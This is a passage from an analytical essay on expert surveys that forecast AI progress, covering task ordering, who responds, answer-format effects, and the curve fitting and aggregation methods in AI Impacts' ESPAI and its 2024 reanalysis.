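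The changes between surveys suggest that respondents didn't work out a date for HLMI from its parts. From 2022 to 2023, the HLMI date moved thirteen years earlier. The 32 tasks that appeared in both surveys moved earlier by an average of one year, and eleven moved later. The HLMI date also moved more in proportion to its distance. The wait for HLMI shrank by about a third, while one year is a much smaller fraction of most waits of up to ten years. Grace and colleagues also compared eighteen tasks with the forecasts from 2016. Fifteen had moved later, although HLMI had moved earlier. The release of ChatGPT and the excitement that followed seem to have changed researchers' general impression of AI more than their view of any particular task.

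### Researchers on their own jobs

When AI Impacts asked the occupations group to name a job that would be among the last to become automatable, more of them named a job in computing and mathematics than in any other field. Grace and colleagues sorted the answers into standard job categories and list the five largest.

| Category | Answers |
|---|---|
| Computer and mathematical | 91 |
| Life, physical and social science | 77 |
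| Healthcare practitioners and technical | 56 |
| Management | 49 |
| Arts, design, entertainment, sports and media | 39 |

The top two categories account for 168 of these 312 answers, and construction is not among the five categories. This weakens the idea that the occupations question produced late dates by making respondents think of roofers and bomb-disposal officers, because more of them seem to have thought of people like themselves.

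One explanation for the late dates given for research is that AI researchers know their own work better than other people's. They know how much of their day goes on abandoned ideas, broken experiments and arguments about what a result means, but they may suppose that a roofer's day consists of laying tiles. If so, roofers would put roofing last if they were surveyed, and the late dates for research reflect who answered.

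A different explanation is that some respondents thought AI research would be one of the last human jobs because automating it would soon lead to the automation of all the others. On this view, AI researchers have work as long as people still have to improve the machines. Once machines can improve themselves, they will soon learn whatever jobs remain. Anyone who believed this should have dated the automation of all occupations only shortly after that of AI research.

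### Why technical work might come first

Software can often check whether a technical task has been done correctly, for example by running tests on a program or verifying each step of a formal proof. A laboratory can therefore give a model millions of such problems and reward the answers that pass, without paying people to judge them. History essays and marketing plans can't be checked this way. ESPAI's question about fine-tuning a language model includes such a check, since the new version must score higher on a benchmark chosen beforehand.

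Much technical work is also entirely digital. A programmer receives files and produces files, so a machine needs no hands to do the job. One expert in the 2009 survey predicted that within thirty years computers would probably do virtually all the intellectual work of doctors, lawyers, scientists and programmers "for pennies an hour", and that the cost of capable robots would then fall. By contrast, ESPAI's respondents expected machines to be able to wire a house two years before they could write a machine-learning paper.

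AI laboratories also have reason to automate programming and research first, because this is the work they do most. They understand it, employ people who can judge it and gain directly from automating it. ESPAI asks only about feasibility, but what a laboratory could build within a year depends partly on how much effort it has already put into similar tasks.

In 2023, AI Impacts asked some respondents about the argument that AI research could speed itself up. According to this argument, if AI systems did nearly all research and development, technological progress could become more than ten times faster in under five years. Of the 299 people who answered, 29% thought the argument likely to be broadly correct, 24% gave it about an even chance and 47% thought it unlikely. Someone who accepts it should be reluctant to put automated research long after the other milestones, because automating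 research earlier would bring those milestones forward. A late date for research implies that people must first teach machines nearly everything else at the ordinary pace.

The AI Futures Project builds this order into its milestones. Its Automated Coder milestone compares the AI's value with that of the human engineers, so an AI can reach it without being able to do everything the engineers do. Suppose that a company's engineers produce 100 units of software a month without AI, the AI alone produces 300, and together they produce 500. Dismissing the engineers would reduce monthly output by 200 units, while giving up the AI would reduce it by 400. If the company had to choose, it would keep the AI, so the AI would have reached the milestone even though the engineers still added substantially to output. Programming would not yet be fully automatable in ESPAI's sense, because machines could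 not do the whole occupation unaided.

The Superhuman AI Researcher milestone applies a similar comparison to research, but against the best human researchers. This bar is higher than ESPAI's because ESPAI doesn't mention the best humans, but lower because the AI need not be better at every part of the job. The team's forecast of an "intelligence explosion" in 2027 depends on machines reaching this level while many other jobs, especially physical ones, still need people. ESPAI's combined answers give the opposite order, with machines able to do those other jobs before they can do research.

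### Why it might come late

The arguments on the other side rest on the judgement that research requires. A researcher has to decide which question is worth a year's work, notice that a surprising result is probably a mistake, and give up on an idea at the right time. These decisions may not be tested for years, if ever, so a laboratory can't quickly and repeatedly reward a model for making them well. ESPAI's research tasks require different amounts of this judgement. In the replication task, the question and method come from the original study. In the paper-writing task, the machine is given the question but has to choose a method, and a machine doing an AI researcher's job has to choose both. The forecast dates get later as the tasks require more of this judgement.

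Many sciences also depend on physical experiments. A chemist has to make the compound, and a biologist may have to wait months for mice to grow old. Even a brilliant machine would have to wait as long, and it would need robots or human assistants. This argument applies fully to Nobel-winning research in medicine but hardly at all to mathematics, so it can't explain why ESPAI's respondents gave such late dates for proving theorems.

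AI research lies somewhere between the two. Its experiments run on computers, but they need large numbers of expensive chips, and a thousand automated researchers might spend most of their time waiting to use them. Grace and colleagues found some evidence that researchers see computing power as a tighter limit than researcher effort. They asked respondents how AI progress over the previous decade would have changed if there had been only half as much of each of several inputs. Respondents thought that a smaller fall in the cost of computing would have held AI back most, and that halving researcher effort or progress in algorithms would have mattered least. If that is right, an unlimited supply of machine researchers would speed up progress less than one might expect. The answers are not very reliable, though. Grace and colleagues suspect that some respondents misunderstood the question, because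 so many said that halving an input would have made no difference or would have prevented all progress. The effect of halving a human workforce may also be a poor guide to the effect of multiplying it by a thousand.

One of the 2009 respondents thought that tools would need time to mature even in a crash programme with massive funding, because researchers build each generation of tools with the previous one.

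The arguments for early automation mostly concern programming and proof, where answers can be checked, while the arguments for later automation mostly concern research as a whole, which also requires judgement and physical experiments. If a survey asks only about "science", each respondent has to decide which of the two to predict a date for.

### Newer surveys and the word "Nobel"

LEAP covered scientific work in a separate survey. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) describes the panel's first three waves, which covered general AI progress, AI in scientific discovery, and adoption and social effects. Panellists spent a median of 44 minutes on each wave, compared with 16 minutes for the whole ESPAI questionnaire, according to its organisers. They also wrote more than 460,000 words explaining their forecasts. These explanations are particularly useful for questions about the order in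 which AI will take on different kinds of work, because they can show whether someone who places research late has in mind practical work, such as experiments on laboratory mice, or the need for good judgement.

In its 2026 wave on AGI, the Forecasting Research Institute also asked for forecasts on METR's time-horizon benchmark, which measures AI by the length of the tasks it can complete, and about factors that might enable or block AGI by 2040. LEAP's definition of AGI ties it more closely to the automation of research than ESPAI's does, because it leaves out mainly physical occupations. A panellist who expects AGI in 2050 must expect machines to do at least 90% of an AI researcher's useful non-physical tasks by then, at the level of a very good professional. Slow automation of physical jobs, such as an electrician's, would not be a reason to expect AGI later than automated research.

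Other recent forecasts also use Nobel-level science as a benchmark, as the 2009 survey did, but with different requirements. The systems biologist Hiroaki Kitano proposed the Nobel Turing Challenge, which is to build a machine that makes a discovery on a par with top human research. According to Scientific American, the system must generate hypotheses, plan experiments and analyse data without human intervention, and the target date is 2050. In late 2025, Semafor quoted a researcher who thought AI would almost certainly reach this level eventually and said, "The question is if it will take 50 years or 10."

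Kitano's challenge and the 2009 question both refer to the Nobel prize, but they can call for different dates. Imagine that in 2029 a biologist suspects that a certain protein protects nerve cells. An AI system designs the experiments, technicians carry them out, and the system finds a mechanism in the data that nobody had thought of. Even if the discovery is worth a Nobel prize, it does not win Kitano's challenge, because a person supplied the hypothesis. Someone answering the 2009 question might well count it as Nobel-quality scientific work, depending on how much of the credit she gives to the biologist. The discovery is also little evidence about whether machines could do the biologist's job, because a single great discovery is a much narrower achievement than a career in research.

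### Asking about the order directly

All the surveys in this section asked for dates or for probabilities by particular years. Readers can compare these answers, but even perfectly consistent dates don't show how likely one milestone is to come before another. Suppose a respondent gives theorem-proving an equal chance of arriving in 2035 or 2060, and house wiring an equal chance of arriving in 2037 or 2062. She could give these same dates whether or not she thinks the two milestones are related. If she thinks both depend on the same breakthrough, they arrive either in 2035 and 2037 or in 2060 and 2062, so theorem-proving always comes first. If she thinks they are unrelated, all four combinations of dates are equally likely, and theorem-proving comes first only 75% of the time, because in one combination wiring arrives in 2037 and theorem-proving in 2060.

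A survey team that wants to know which work machines will master first should therefore ask directly: "What is the probability that machines will be able to do all the work of an AI researcher before they can do all the work of an electrician?" If respondents also answered the date questions, the team could check their dates against this answer. The 2009 survey came close to this by including follow-up questions for individual respondents, which was practical with 21 people. In a survey of thousands, the team could set up the questionnaire to compare each respondent's dates and flag any that put AI research after HLMI. The respondent could then change one of the dates or explain why she thinks both are right.

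## Choosing whom to ask

Respondents need to know something about both jobs to say whether machines will master an AI researcher's work before an electrician's. The main surveys have mostly asked people who know only AI research. Even among people interested in AI, median dates ranged from 2039 to 2065 when two survey teams gave seven groups the same definition of HLMI.

### Seven groups, one definition

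Müller and Bostrom invited four groups to take their survey in 2012 and 2013. The first had attended a conference on the philosophy and theory of AI, which Müller organised in Thessaloniki. Most were theorists, and many doubted large claims about easy progress. The second had attended two conferences on AGI in Oxford, where the typical participant did technical work and wanted the field to return to building general intelligence. The third was a Greek professional association that admits only published AI researchers, and the fourth was the hundred most-cited living authors in AI.

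Toby Walsh, an AI researcher in Sydney, reused the definition in early 2017 for *Expert and Non-Expert Opinion about Technological Unemployment*. He surveyed authors from two AI conferences, robotics specialists, and readers of The Conversation, a website where academics write about the news.

| Survey | Group | Answered | 10% | 50% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Müller and Bostrom | Philosophy and theory of AI conference | 43 of 88 (49%) | 2023 | 2048 | 2080 |
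| | AGI conferences | 72 of 111 (65%) | 2022 | 2040 | 2065 |
| | Greek AI association | 26 of about 250 (10%) | 2020 | 2050 | 2093 |
| | Most-cited authors | 29 of 100 (29%) | 2024 | 2050 | 2070 |
| | All four groups | 170 of 549 (31%) | 2022 | 2040 | 2075 |
| Walsh | AI authors | 200 | 2035 | 2061 | 2109 |
| | Robotics specialists | 101 | 2033 | 2065 | 2118 |
| | Readers of The Conversation | 548 | 2026 | 2039 | 2060 |

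Müller and Bostrom's well-known median of 2040 is also the median of their AGI group, while the other three groups had medians of 2048 or 2050. The AGI participants were the most likely to reply and supplied 72 of the 170 answers. If each group had been given equal weight, the overall median would probably have been later.

Walsh pointed out that only 29 of Müller and Bostrom's 170 respondents were leading experts, and that people who work on AGI might be predisposed to expect it soon. But the AI authors he surveyed gave a date eleven years later than Müller and Bostrom's most-cited authors did, so the presence of AGI enthusiasts can't explain the whole difference between the two surveys. His questionnaire may also have contributed, because it asked respondents to judge whether each of 70 occupations was at risk of automation before they gave dates for HLMI. Some very late dates in ESPAI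 also followed questions about particular occupations.

Walsh's readers and experts answered the same questionnaire, so the order of the questions can't explain why the readers gave earlier dates. But the readers were a poor sample of the public. They followed a link in an article about an AI program that had just beaten top poker players, which also discussed how many jobs machines might take. People who choose to read such an article may well expect faster progress than people who skip it. About 85% of the site's readers have a degree, and 40% reported an income of at least $100,000.

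Senior researchers were more sceptical in a poll that Walsh describes. In March 2016, Oren Etzioni asked 193 fellows of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) when "superintelligence" would arrive, and 80 replied, including Geoffrey Hinton and Rodney Brooks. None chose the next ten years, 7.5% chose 10 to 25 years, 67.5% chose more than 25 years and 25% chose "never". However, superintelligence is much more demanding than HLMI, and "more than 25 years" has no upper limit.

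### Twenty thousand addresses

AI Impacts chooses whom to invite by where they have published, which leaves less room for the organisers' own idea of an expert. For the 2023 ESPAI, it collected about 21,800 authors' names from six AI venues and found email addresses for 20,066 of them. Of the 18,459 people whose addresses worked, 2,778 (15%) replied. In 2022, it had written to a random half of the authors at two conferences, and 738 people (17%) took part.

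The team first offered $50 to one pilot group and nothing to another. The paid group responded at a substantially higher rate, so the team then offered $50 to everyone, and also sent an advance notice and at least four reminders. The invitation described the topic only as "the future of AI progress", so that people would not decide whether to take part based on their opinions about risk. However, it named some of the organisers and linked to earlier surveys.

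Müller and Bostrom had been much more open. In their letter, they told the most-cited authors that the results would appear in Bostrom's forthcoming book, *Superintelligence: Paths, Dangers, Strategies*. Recipients who found that subject silly could ignore the letter once they saw the title, although Müller and Bostrom asked for an answer "even (or especially) if you think this exercise is futile or misguided".

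Response rates have fallen as the invitation lists have grown. Sandberg and Bostrom received 35 responses in 2011, from 41% of the people they asked. Zhang and colleagues received 524 responses in 2019 and 2020, a rate of 20%, and used 296 of them for their forecasts. Grace defends ESPAI's 15% by citing an analysis of 199 surveys. The median rate in that analysis was 26%, but the expected rate for surveys sent to more than 20,000 people was about 10%.

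A low response rate doesn't by itself distort the result. Suppose a team invites 1,000 researchers, half of whom expect HLMI around 2040 and half around 2070. If 15% of each half reply, the replies still represent both halves equally. If 20% of the first half and 10% of the second reply, the overall rate is still 15%, but two-thirds of the replies come from people who expect HLMI early. A high response rate also doesn't correct for an unrepresentative list of invitees. Müller and Bostrom's AGI group had the highest rate in the table, but even if everyone had replied, the results would have described only people who attend AGI conferences.

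### Who replied

Grace and colleagues compared public information about 369 respondents and 589 non-respondents to the 2023 survey. People who worked in industry were 61% as common among respondents as among non-respondents, and women were about two-thirds as common. Authors with at least 1,000 citations were 69% as likely to respond as the average invitee. Zhang's team had found a similar pattern, with academics overrepresented and productive, highly cited researchers underrepresented.

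These imbalances affect the forecast only if the missing people would have given different dates. Region is the clearest case. Respondents who took their first degree in Asia expected HLMI eleven years earlier than everyone else, and Grace reports that people with first degrees from Asia were 84% as likely as average to reply. They made up about 39% of respondents whose region is known. At an equal response rate they would have made up about 46%, which would have moved the 2047 date earlier by less than a year, because seven percent of an eleven-year difference is under a year.

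Citation counts and time in the field had no significant effect on HLMI dates, but each quarter of the citation ranking contained only 53 to 63 people, and a comparison of such small groups could miss a difference of several years. Venue seems to matter less. HLMI dates from authors at the two original conferences differed by about three months from those of people who had published only at the four venues added in 2023.

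The effect of surveying few industry staff is harder to assess. Grace and colleagues found no significant link between most of the characteristics they checked and beliefs about HLMI, but "industry" includes people at banks and carmakers as well as the few companies that build the most advanced models. Staff at those companies may have used systems that nobody outside has seen, and they know what their employer plans to spend on the next one. Many also own shares in the company or joined because they already expected rapid progress, so their early dates could reflect better information or stronger hopes. A survey of published authors misses some of them, since researchers whose employers keep their work secret have no recent papers through which the survey could find them.

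### Whether worried people are more likely to answer

The best-known criticism of ESPAI concerns its questions about human extinction, to which respondents gave a median chance of 5%. In Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, several researchers argued that the survey leaned towards alarm. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of AAAI, read the questions and declined to answer. He objected that many of them took an "AI-doomer, existential-risk perspective", and that some required respondents to assume HLMI would one day exist. Tim van Erven of the University of Amsterdam took part and later regretted it. Margaret Mitchell of the AI company Hugging Face ignored the invitation, as she generally does when strangers email her requests for extra work. She suspected that the people who do reply are more junior or keener to be heard, and she criticised AI Impacts for leaving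 out conferences on AI ethics.

Critics also pointed to the survey's funding, which came from Open Philanthropy and the Survival and Flourishing Fund. Open Philanthropy has ties to effective altruism, a movement that tries to do as much good as possible and treats advanced AI as a threat to humanity.

Grace replies that such work is easy to fund, so her team has little reason to please anyone. Much of the money goes to respondents to reduce bias, and it would be odd to spend $100,000 on that and then introduce bias. This is a good answer to a charge of deliberate distortion, but people who worry about extinction may still write more questions about it. The HLMI date is less exposed to this influence because its question doesn't mention risk and has hardly changed since 2016.

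Her evidence about who takes part is mixed. In 2022 she varied the logos on the invitation, including those of groups known for their concern about AI risk, and each combination had a response rate of 8–9% before reminders. She admits that this was not a careful experiment. About 15% of people who open the survey leave without answering anything, but extinction first comes up on the third page, and 95% of those who answer one question finish. In 2024 she gave people who declined a link where they could explain why. Only twelve used it, and two of them declined because they feared the consequences of such research.

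Grace also notes that only 10.3% of respondents had thought "a great deal" about the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines, which she treats as a rough upper limit on the share who were AI safety researchers. But concern extends beyond specialists, since 1,113 of the 2,778 respondents had thought about the subject "a lot" or "a great deal". More convincingly, when she kept only the people who had thought about it a little or very little, their median estimate of the chance of extinction or similar disempowerment was still 5%. Few of them can have joined the survey out of worry about the subject. An analyst could apply the same test to the published HLMI answers.

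Forecast dates may also be skewed because people who think the milestone is impossible or meaningless refuse to answer. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, a longstanding critic of AI, told Müller and Bostrom that he "wouldn't think of responding to such a biased questionnaire". They then chose 28 non-respondents at random from the philosophy conference and the most-cited authors, and urged them by personal email to answer. Three of them did. The two from the most-cited group expected HLMI around 2025, 25 years before their group's median, while the one from the philosophy conference gave a date decades after that group's median. Müller and Bostrom found no sign that non-respondents expected HLMI later, but three people are far too few to show whether they did. People as hostile as Dreyfus are also the least likely to answer a second request.

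Surveys of AI researchers can give very different results depending on what they ask. According to Responsible AI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, a team at University College London asked more than 4,000 researchers in over 90 countries what worried them most about AI, and concluded that existential threat was not their main concern. This need not contradict ESPAI, since a researcher can put the risk of extinction at 5% and still worry more about misinformation. Grace thinks the London survey's method was weaker than ESPAI's because its response rate was 4% and its choice of whom to invite was less transparent.

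### Panels and superforecasters

When a team surveys new people each time, readers can't tell whether opinions have changed or only the respondents. In Zhang and colleagues' 2019 survey, newly invited researchers gave almost the same date as ESPAI's respondents had in 2016. But the people who took part in both surveys moved their forecast from 2062 to 2076.

LEAP follows its members over time. They include economists and policy researchers as well as AI specialists, so the panel covers subjects that conference authors may know little about, such as how firms adopt technology. The members' written explanations also show where they disagree. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, for example, optimists and pessimists agreed that faster progress raises the risk of catastrophe because it leaves society less time to adapt, but disagreed about whether a catastrophe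 would be bad enough to kill a tenth of humanity. However, the panel reflects its organisers' judgement of who counts as an expert, and only fairly committed people will keep answering long questionnaires.

LEAP also surveys superforecasters, who qualify through their high accuracy in past forecasting tournaments and need no technical knowledge of AI. In the Institute's 2022 tournament, they expected AGI later than the AI experts did. Grace and colleagues report that the superforecasters also gave a median chance of only 0.38% that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, compared with 3% for AI experts and 4.75% for specialists in threats to humanity's survival. The specialists may see dangers that others miss, or they may have chosen their careers because they already believed in those dangers.

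### What knowledge of AI is good for

An AI researcher knows where current systems fail, which remedies her colleagues are trying and how quickly her own area has moved. This knowledge should be most useful for forecasting a single-task milestone a few years away, such as fine-tuning a language model without human help, because the methods needed probably exist already, and less useful for a milestone that covers every human task and may depend on methods nobody has invented. Grace and colleagues accept that specialists in many fields have forecast poorly, and describe their respondents as experts in AI research, not in forecasting.

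Most of those respondents had not studied the question closely either. Only 7.6% said they had thought "a great deal" about when something like HLMI would arrive, so the 2047 date comes largely from people answering a 16-minute questionnaire about a subject outside their daily work. They also may not know their colleagues' views well. When AI Impacts asked how much they disagreed with the typical AI researcher about when HLMI would arrive, only 10% said "a lot", although their individual forecasts were spread over many decades.

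A forecast about all human work also requires knowledge of that work. A specialist in computer vision can judge whether a camera system will recognise a cracked roof tile, but a roofer knows how often the problem is rotten wood underneath, hidden until the tiles come off. Economists can estimate whether investors will keep paying for larger models, and superforecasters are practised at turning such considerations into a probability. A survey team could use all four groups. It could ask roofers what their job involves and AI researchers when machines will be able to do each part, then give both sets of answers to economists and superforecasters before asking them for a date.

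## Choosing the answer format and combining the answers

After choosing its respondents, a survey team has to record their beliefs as numbers and combine those numbers into one forecast. Either step can change the forecast date by decades. In the 2023 ESPAI, the 50% date for HLMI was twice as far away under one answer format as under the other.

### Asking for years or for probabilities

Suppose a respondent thinks the probability that HLMI has not yet arrived halves every 20 years, from 100% today to 50% in 20 years and 25% in 40. A fixed-probabilities question asks her how many years it will take for the chance of HLMI to reach 10%, 50% and 90%, and she should answer 3, 20 and 66. A fixed-years question asks her for the chance that HLMI arrives within 10, 20 and 40 years, and she should answer 29%, 50% and 75%. Both sets of answers lie on the same curve, so a reader should learn the same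 thing from either.

AI Impacts gave each person one format throughout the survey to reduce confusion, so nobody answered both versions. Adamczewski published the raw answers, so readers can compare the two groups.

| Question about HLMI | Consistent respondent | Median answer, 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Years until a 10% chance | 3 | 5 |
| Years until a 50% chance | 20 | 20 |
| Years until a 90% chance | 66 | 50 |
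| Chance within 10 years | 29% | 10% |
| Chance within 20 years | 50% | 30% |
| Chance within 40 years | 75% | 50% |

People asked for years gave answers fairly close to hers, while those asked for probabilities were much more cautious, and their median answer reached 50% only at 40 years. AI Impacts assigned the formats at random, so the two groups should have held similar opinions.

When Grace and colleagues combined the answers within each group, the fixed-probabilities curve reached 50% after 17 years, in 2040, and the fixed-years curve after 34 years, in 2057. The published wait of 24 years combines the two groups. The raw medians of 20 and 40 years also differ by a factor of two, so the curve fitting can't have created the gap.

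The same thing happens with other milestones. Adamczewski gives the example of retail salespeople. When asked how likely machines were to be able to do the job by 2043, the median respondent said 50%. But when others were asked for the year by which the chance would reach 50%, about 85% gave 2043 or earlier.

In 2016, Grace and colleagues had already found the effect in all their forecasting questions and in their pilot studies. AI Impacts' *Chance date bias* reports that it also appeared among workers on Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small jobs for pay. The effect therefore has little to do with expertise in AI.

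### What might cause the gap

None of these authors gives a cause. One plausible explanation is that people start from an easy number and don't move far enough from it. Someone looking for a 50% date starts from today and works forwards, and if she stops too soon, her date is too early. Someone asked for the chance within 20 years may start from zero and work upwards, and if she stops too soon, her probability is too low, which makes her forecast later.

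Respondents may also take the numbers in the question as hints. Asking for the year by which the chance reaches 90% implies that there is such a year and that a sensible person could name it. Asking instead for the chance within 10, 20 and 40 years avoids that implication and lets a sceptic answer zero for all three.

AI Impacts noticed that the fixed-years curves from 2016 were also a little flatter. People who name years may be overconfident and put their 10% and 90% dates too close together. Overconfidence can't be the whole explanation, because a curve that was only flatter would give higher probabilities in the early years. In 2023, the fixed-years group gave only a 10% chance within ten years, while a curve through the median answers of the group that named years passes through about 24% at that point.

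Answer formats can have far larger effects than this. Grace and colleagues cite a study in which college graduates estimated the risk that AI would destroy humanity. Their answers differed by a factor of nearly a million depending on the format, and were much lower when the question gave the odds of some rare events as examples. AI researchers are more used to numbers and may be less easily swayed by the format.

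In 2016, Grace and colleagues found no clear guidance in earlier research on which format produces better forecasts, so they averaged the two. *A Comparison of Two Probability Encoding Methods* (Abbas, Budescu and colleagues, 2008) provides some evidence in favour of fixed years. In its experiment, people did slightly but consistently better when the experimenters fixed the values of a quantity and asked for probabilities. Their estimates were more accurate and less often contradictory, and most participants preferred this method. On that evidence, 2057 deserves somewhat more weight than 2040. But the advantage was slight, and the experimenters presumably measured accuracy on quantities whose true values they could check, so the result may not apply to forecasts of a technology that doesn't exist yet.

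### From three answers to a curve

Grace and colleagues can't average "20 years" with "30%". To combine the formats, they first need a full curve for each person, giving a probability for every year. Each respondent supplies three pairs of a year and a probability, and the team fits a gamma distribution to them. This is a family of curves often used for waiting times, and its formula is

f(t) = t^(k−1) × e^(−t/θ) / (Γ(k) × θ^k).

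t is the number of years from the survey, and f(t) is how densely the probability is packed around that time. The number k sets the shape of the curve, θ stretches it along the time axis, and Γ(k) is a constant that makes the total probability equal 1. If k is a whole number, the formula describes the wait for k breakthroughs that must happen in sequence, each taking θ years on average. With k = 1, it gives the curve of the respondent whose remaining chance halves every 20 years. The probability that the milestone arrives within T years, F(T), is the area under f between 0 and T.

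For each person, the team chooses the k and θ that bring the curve as close as possible to the three answers. If she gave probabilities p₁, p₂ and p₃ for the times t₁, t₂ and t₃, they minimise

(F(t₁) − p₁)² + (F(t₂) − p₂)² + (F(t₃) − p₃)².

A respondent who gave the median answers would put the probability at 10% within 5 years, 50% within 20 years and 90% within 50 years. A curve with k = 1.5 and θ = 17 fits these answers closely, giving 10%, 50% and 88% at those times.

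Other people's answers are harder to fit, because a curve with two adjustable numbers can't always pass through three points. One respondent in Adamczewski's reanalysis gave a 90% chance within 150 years, but the fitted curve gives 99.98%, which almost removes the 10% chance he left for a longer wait. This happens because the fitting formula counts an error of a few percentage points equally wherever it falls, although going from 90% to nearly 100% is a much bigger change of opinion than going from 50% to 60%. Adamczewski thinks more than 15% of the fits are extremely poor. He tried a different measure of error and then curves that pass exactly through all three points, but neither made much difference to the combined forecast.

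Respondents typed their numbers into text boxes and never saw the curves the team later drew for them. A questionnaire could draw the curve immediately and let people adjust it. It could also show someone who had entered 10%, 30% and 50% that these answers put her 50% date 40 years away, and ask whether she meant that. This might reduce the gap between the formats.

### Answers that break the rules

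Before fitting curves to the answers, Grace and colleagues corrected or discarded the ones they couldn't use. When someone typed 2033 instead of 10 years, they corrected it. They discarded answers without a usable number, 568 incomplete answers, and 555 in which the probability fell over time, which is impossible because anything that happens within 10 years also happens within 20. Altogether they discarded nearly 8% of the 17,793 answers about milestones.

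About 200 people gave falling probabilities. Many probably misread the fixed-years question and gave a separate probability for each period. Grace and colleagues suspected this too, because they also removed answers that added up to 100% if the same person had given falling probabilities elsewhere.

The misreading is harder to spot when the numbers rise. Suppose a respondent thinks HLMI has a 20% chance of arriving in the first 10 years, a 30% chance in the next 10 and a 50% chance in the 20 years after that, so she enters 20, 30 and 50. She means an even chance within 20 years, but the analyst, who expects running totals, reads an even chance within 40 years. Because her numbers never fall, they stay in the data and make the fixed-years forecast later. An analyst could look for this in the published data by counting how many sets of three rising answers add up to exactly 100.

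Incomplete answers might have the opposite effect in the fixed-probabilities group. A sceptic who can imagine the probability reaching 10% but not 90% may leave the last box empty, and the team then loses a late forecast. The question people skipped most often in 2023, about the occupation of AI researcher, used fixed probabilities. Such losses are too small to double a date, but they would widen the gap between the two groups.

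Some people wrote "never" or "infinity". In 2022, the team replaced these words with the largest number of years that anyone else had given, and in 2023 with 100,000,000 years. The exact figure didn't affect the results, because someone who says "never" adds almost nothing to the average probability in any year that matters. It would, however, greatly change an average of years. The mean answer for a 90% chance of HLMI was about 457,000 years, while the median was 50. Four people saying "never", out of the roughly 860 who received that version of the question, would be enough to produce a mean that large.

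### Combining two people

With a curve for each person, Grace and colleagues take one year at a time and average everyone's probabilities for it. For n people, the combined curve is

A(t) = (F₁(t) + F₂(t) + … + Fₙ(t)) / n,

and the published date is the year in which A reaches 50%.

Two imaginary forecasters show what this does. Both think the remaining chance halves at regular intervals, every 10 years for the first forecaster and every 100 years for the second. Their medians are therefore 10 and 100 years, and the averaged curve is

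A(t) = 1 − ½ × (2^(−t/10) + 2^(−t/100)).

The average of the two forecasts reaches 50% after about 26 years, when the first forecaster gives a probability of 83.5% and the second gives 16.5%. Other ways of combining the two forecasts produce quite different numbers.

| Summary | Result | What it tells a reader |
|---|---|---|
| 50% point of the averaged curve | 26 years | When arrival becomes an even bet for someone who trusts both forecasters equally |
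| Geometric mean of the medians (the square root of 10 × 100) | 32 years | The wait that is as many times longer than one median as it is shorter than the other |
| Ordinary mean of the medians | 55 years | The point halfway between the two medians on the calendar |

Only the first is a statement about probability. The averaged curve has already reached 65% by 55 years, so 55 years would be much too late as the date with a 50% chance. The geometric mean suits estimates that differ by multiples, as these two people's do, but it uses only their medians and ignores how sure they are.

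The averaged curve also limits how far one sceptic can move the date. If the second forecaster's median were 1,000 years instead of 100, the ordinary mean would rise to 505 years and the geometric mean to 100, but the averaged curve would reach 50% after 49 years. The sceptic has a larger effect on the late part of the curve. With the original pair, the averaged curve reaches 10% after about 3 years, mostly because of the first forecaster, but takes 232 years to reach 90%, because the second forecaster gives a 20% chance that the wait will be longer than that.

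An analyst can instead take the median probability for each year. Suppose a third forecaster, whose median is 20 years, joins the original pair.

| Method | 10% | 50% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean of the three probabilities | 3 years | 23 years | 175 years |
| Median of the three probabilities | 3 years | 20 years | 66 years |

The median follows the middle forecaster, so the most sceptical one could say "never" without changing it. The resulting curve is tidier and looks more certain because it ignores how far the other forecasts are from the middle one. Someone planning for the possibility that the sceptic is right would want the mean.

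### The 2024 reanalysis

When Adamczewski reanalysed the 2023 answers, he reconsidered, among other things, whether to use the mean or the median. AI Impacts published his work in December 2024. *Reanalyzing the 2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (Weinstein-Raun, 2024) announced it, along with open-source code that lets anyone repeat or change the calculations. The earlier analysis had required someone to run a set of files by hand in an undocumented order.

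Adamczewski made four changes. He replaced the gamma curves with ones that match each person's answers exactly, and he took the median probability instead of the mean. He also pooled the answers about every task with those about every occupation, giving the two questions equal weight. Finally, he shaded the area on his graph that contains the middle half of respondents.

| Forecast from the 2023 answers | 20% | 50% | 80% |
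|---|---|---|---|
| Every task, original method | 2031 | 2047 | 2110 |
| Every occupation, original method | 2051 | 2110 | 2843 |
| Both questions pooled, Adamczewski's method | 2048 | 2073 | 2103 |

(Grace and colleagues give 2116, not 2110, as the 50% date for occupations.)

The 50% date is 26 years later than the well-known 2047. Almost all of this difference comes from adding the occupations question, whose dates had always been much later. When Adamczewski applied his other changes to each question separately, the median years hardly changed.

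The 80% date moved the other way, to 2103, which is earlier than the original date for either question. Pooling alone could not have caused this, so the switch to the median must be responsible, because the respondents who consider full automation almost impossible no longer hold the curve down. Adamczewski rates the switch's effect on the numbers as high and his confidence that it is an improvement as "very low". He chose the median partly because it gives the same answer whether the analyst combines probabilities or years.

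He also considered the geometric mean of odds, which many forecasters recommend and which gives more weight to extreme opinions. If one person says 10% and another says 1%, the ordinary mean is 5.5%. If the second person says 0.1% instead, the ordinary mean only falls to about 5%, although that person now thinks the event is ten times less likely. The geometric mean of odds falls from about 3.2% to 1%. But the method doesn't work on ESPAI's data, because a single answer of 0% makes the combined forecast zero, and many respondents gave 0% or 100%.

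Adamczewski's graph shows how divided the respondents were. For 2048, the middle half gave probabilities from 1% to 60%. On occupations, one large group gave probabilities near 0% for 2080 and 2100, and another near 100%.

Adamczewski pooled the answers because he expected readers to remember only one number anyway, and they had been choosing the earlier one. He looked at 20 works that cited the 2023 results and found seven that gave a date for human-level AI. Six of them reported only the tasks question, and one reported both tasks and occupations. His concern is reasonable, but readers can misunderstand a pooled number too. A post on LessWrong shared the reanalysis under the title *Experts' AI timelines are longer than you have been told*. That is fair to readers who had heard only about 2047, but the experts' timelines had not become longer, since the reanalysis used the same answers from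 October 2023.

### When a share of votes became a probability

A dispute over LEAP in late 2025 concerned another answer format, a version of panel resolution. The Forecasting Research Institute had described three scenarios for 2030, with slow, moderate and rapid progress in AI. It asked panellists what percentage of the panel would, at the end of 2030, choose each one as the best match for what had happened.

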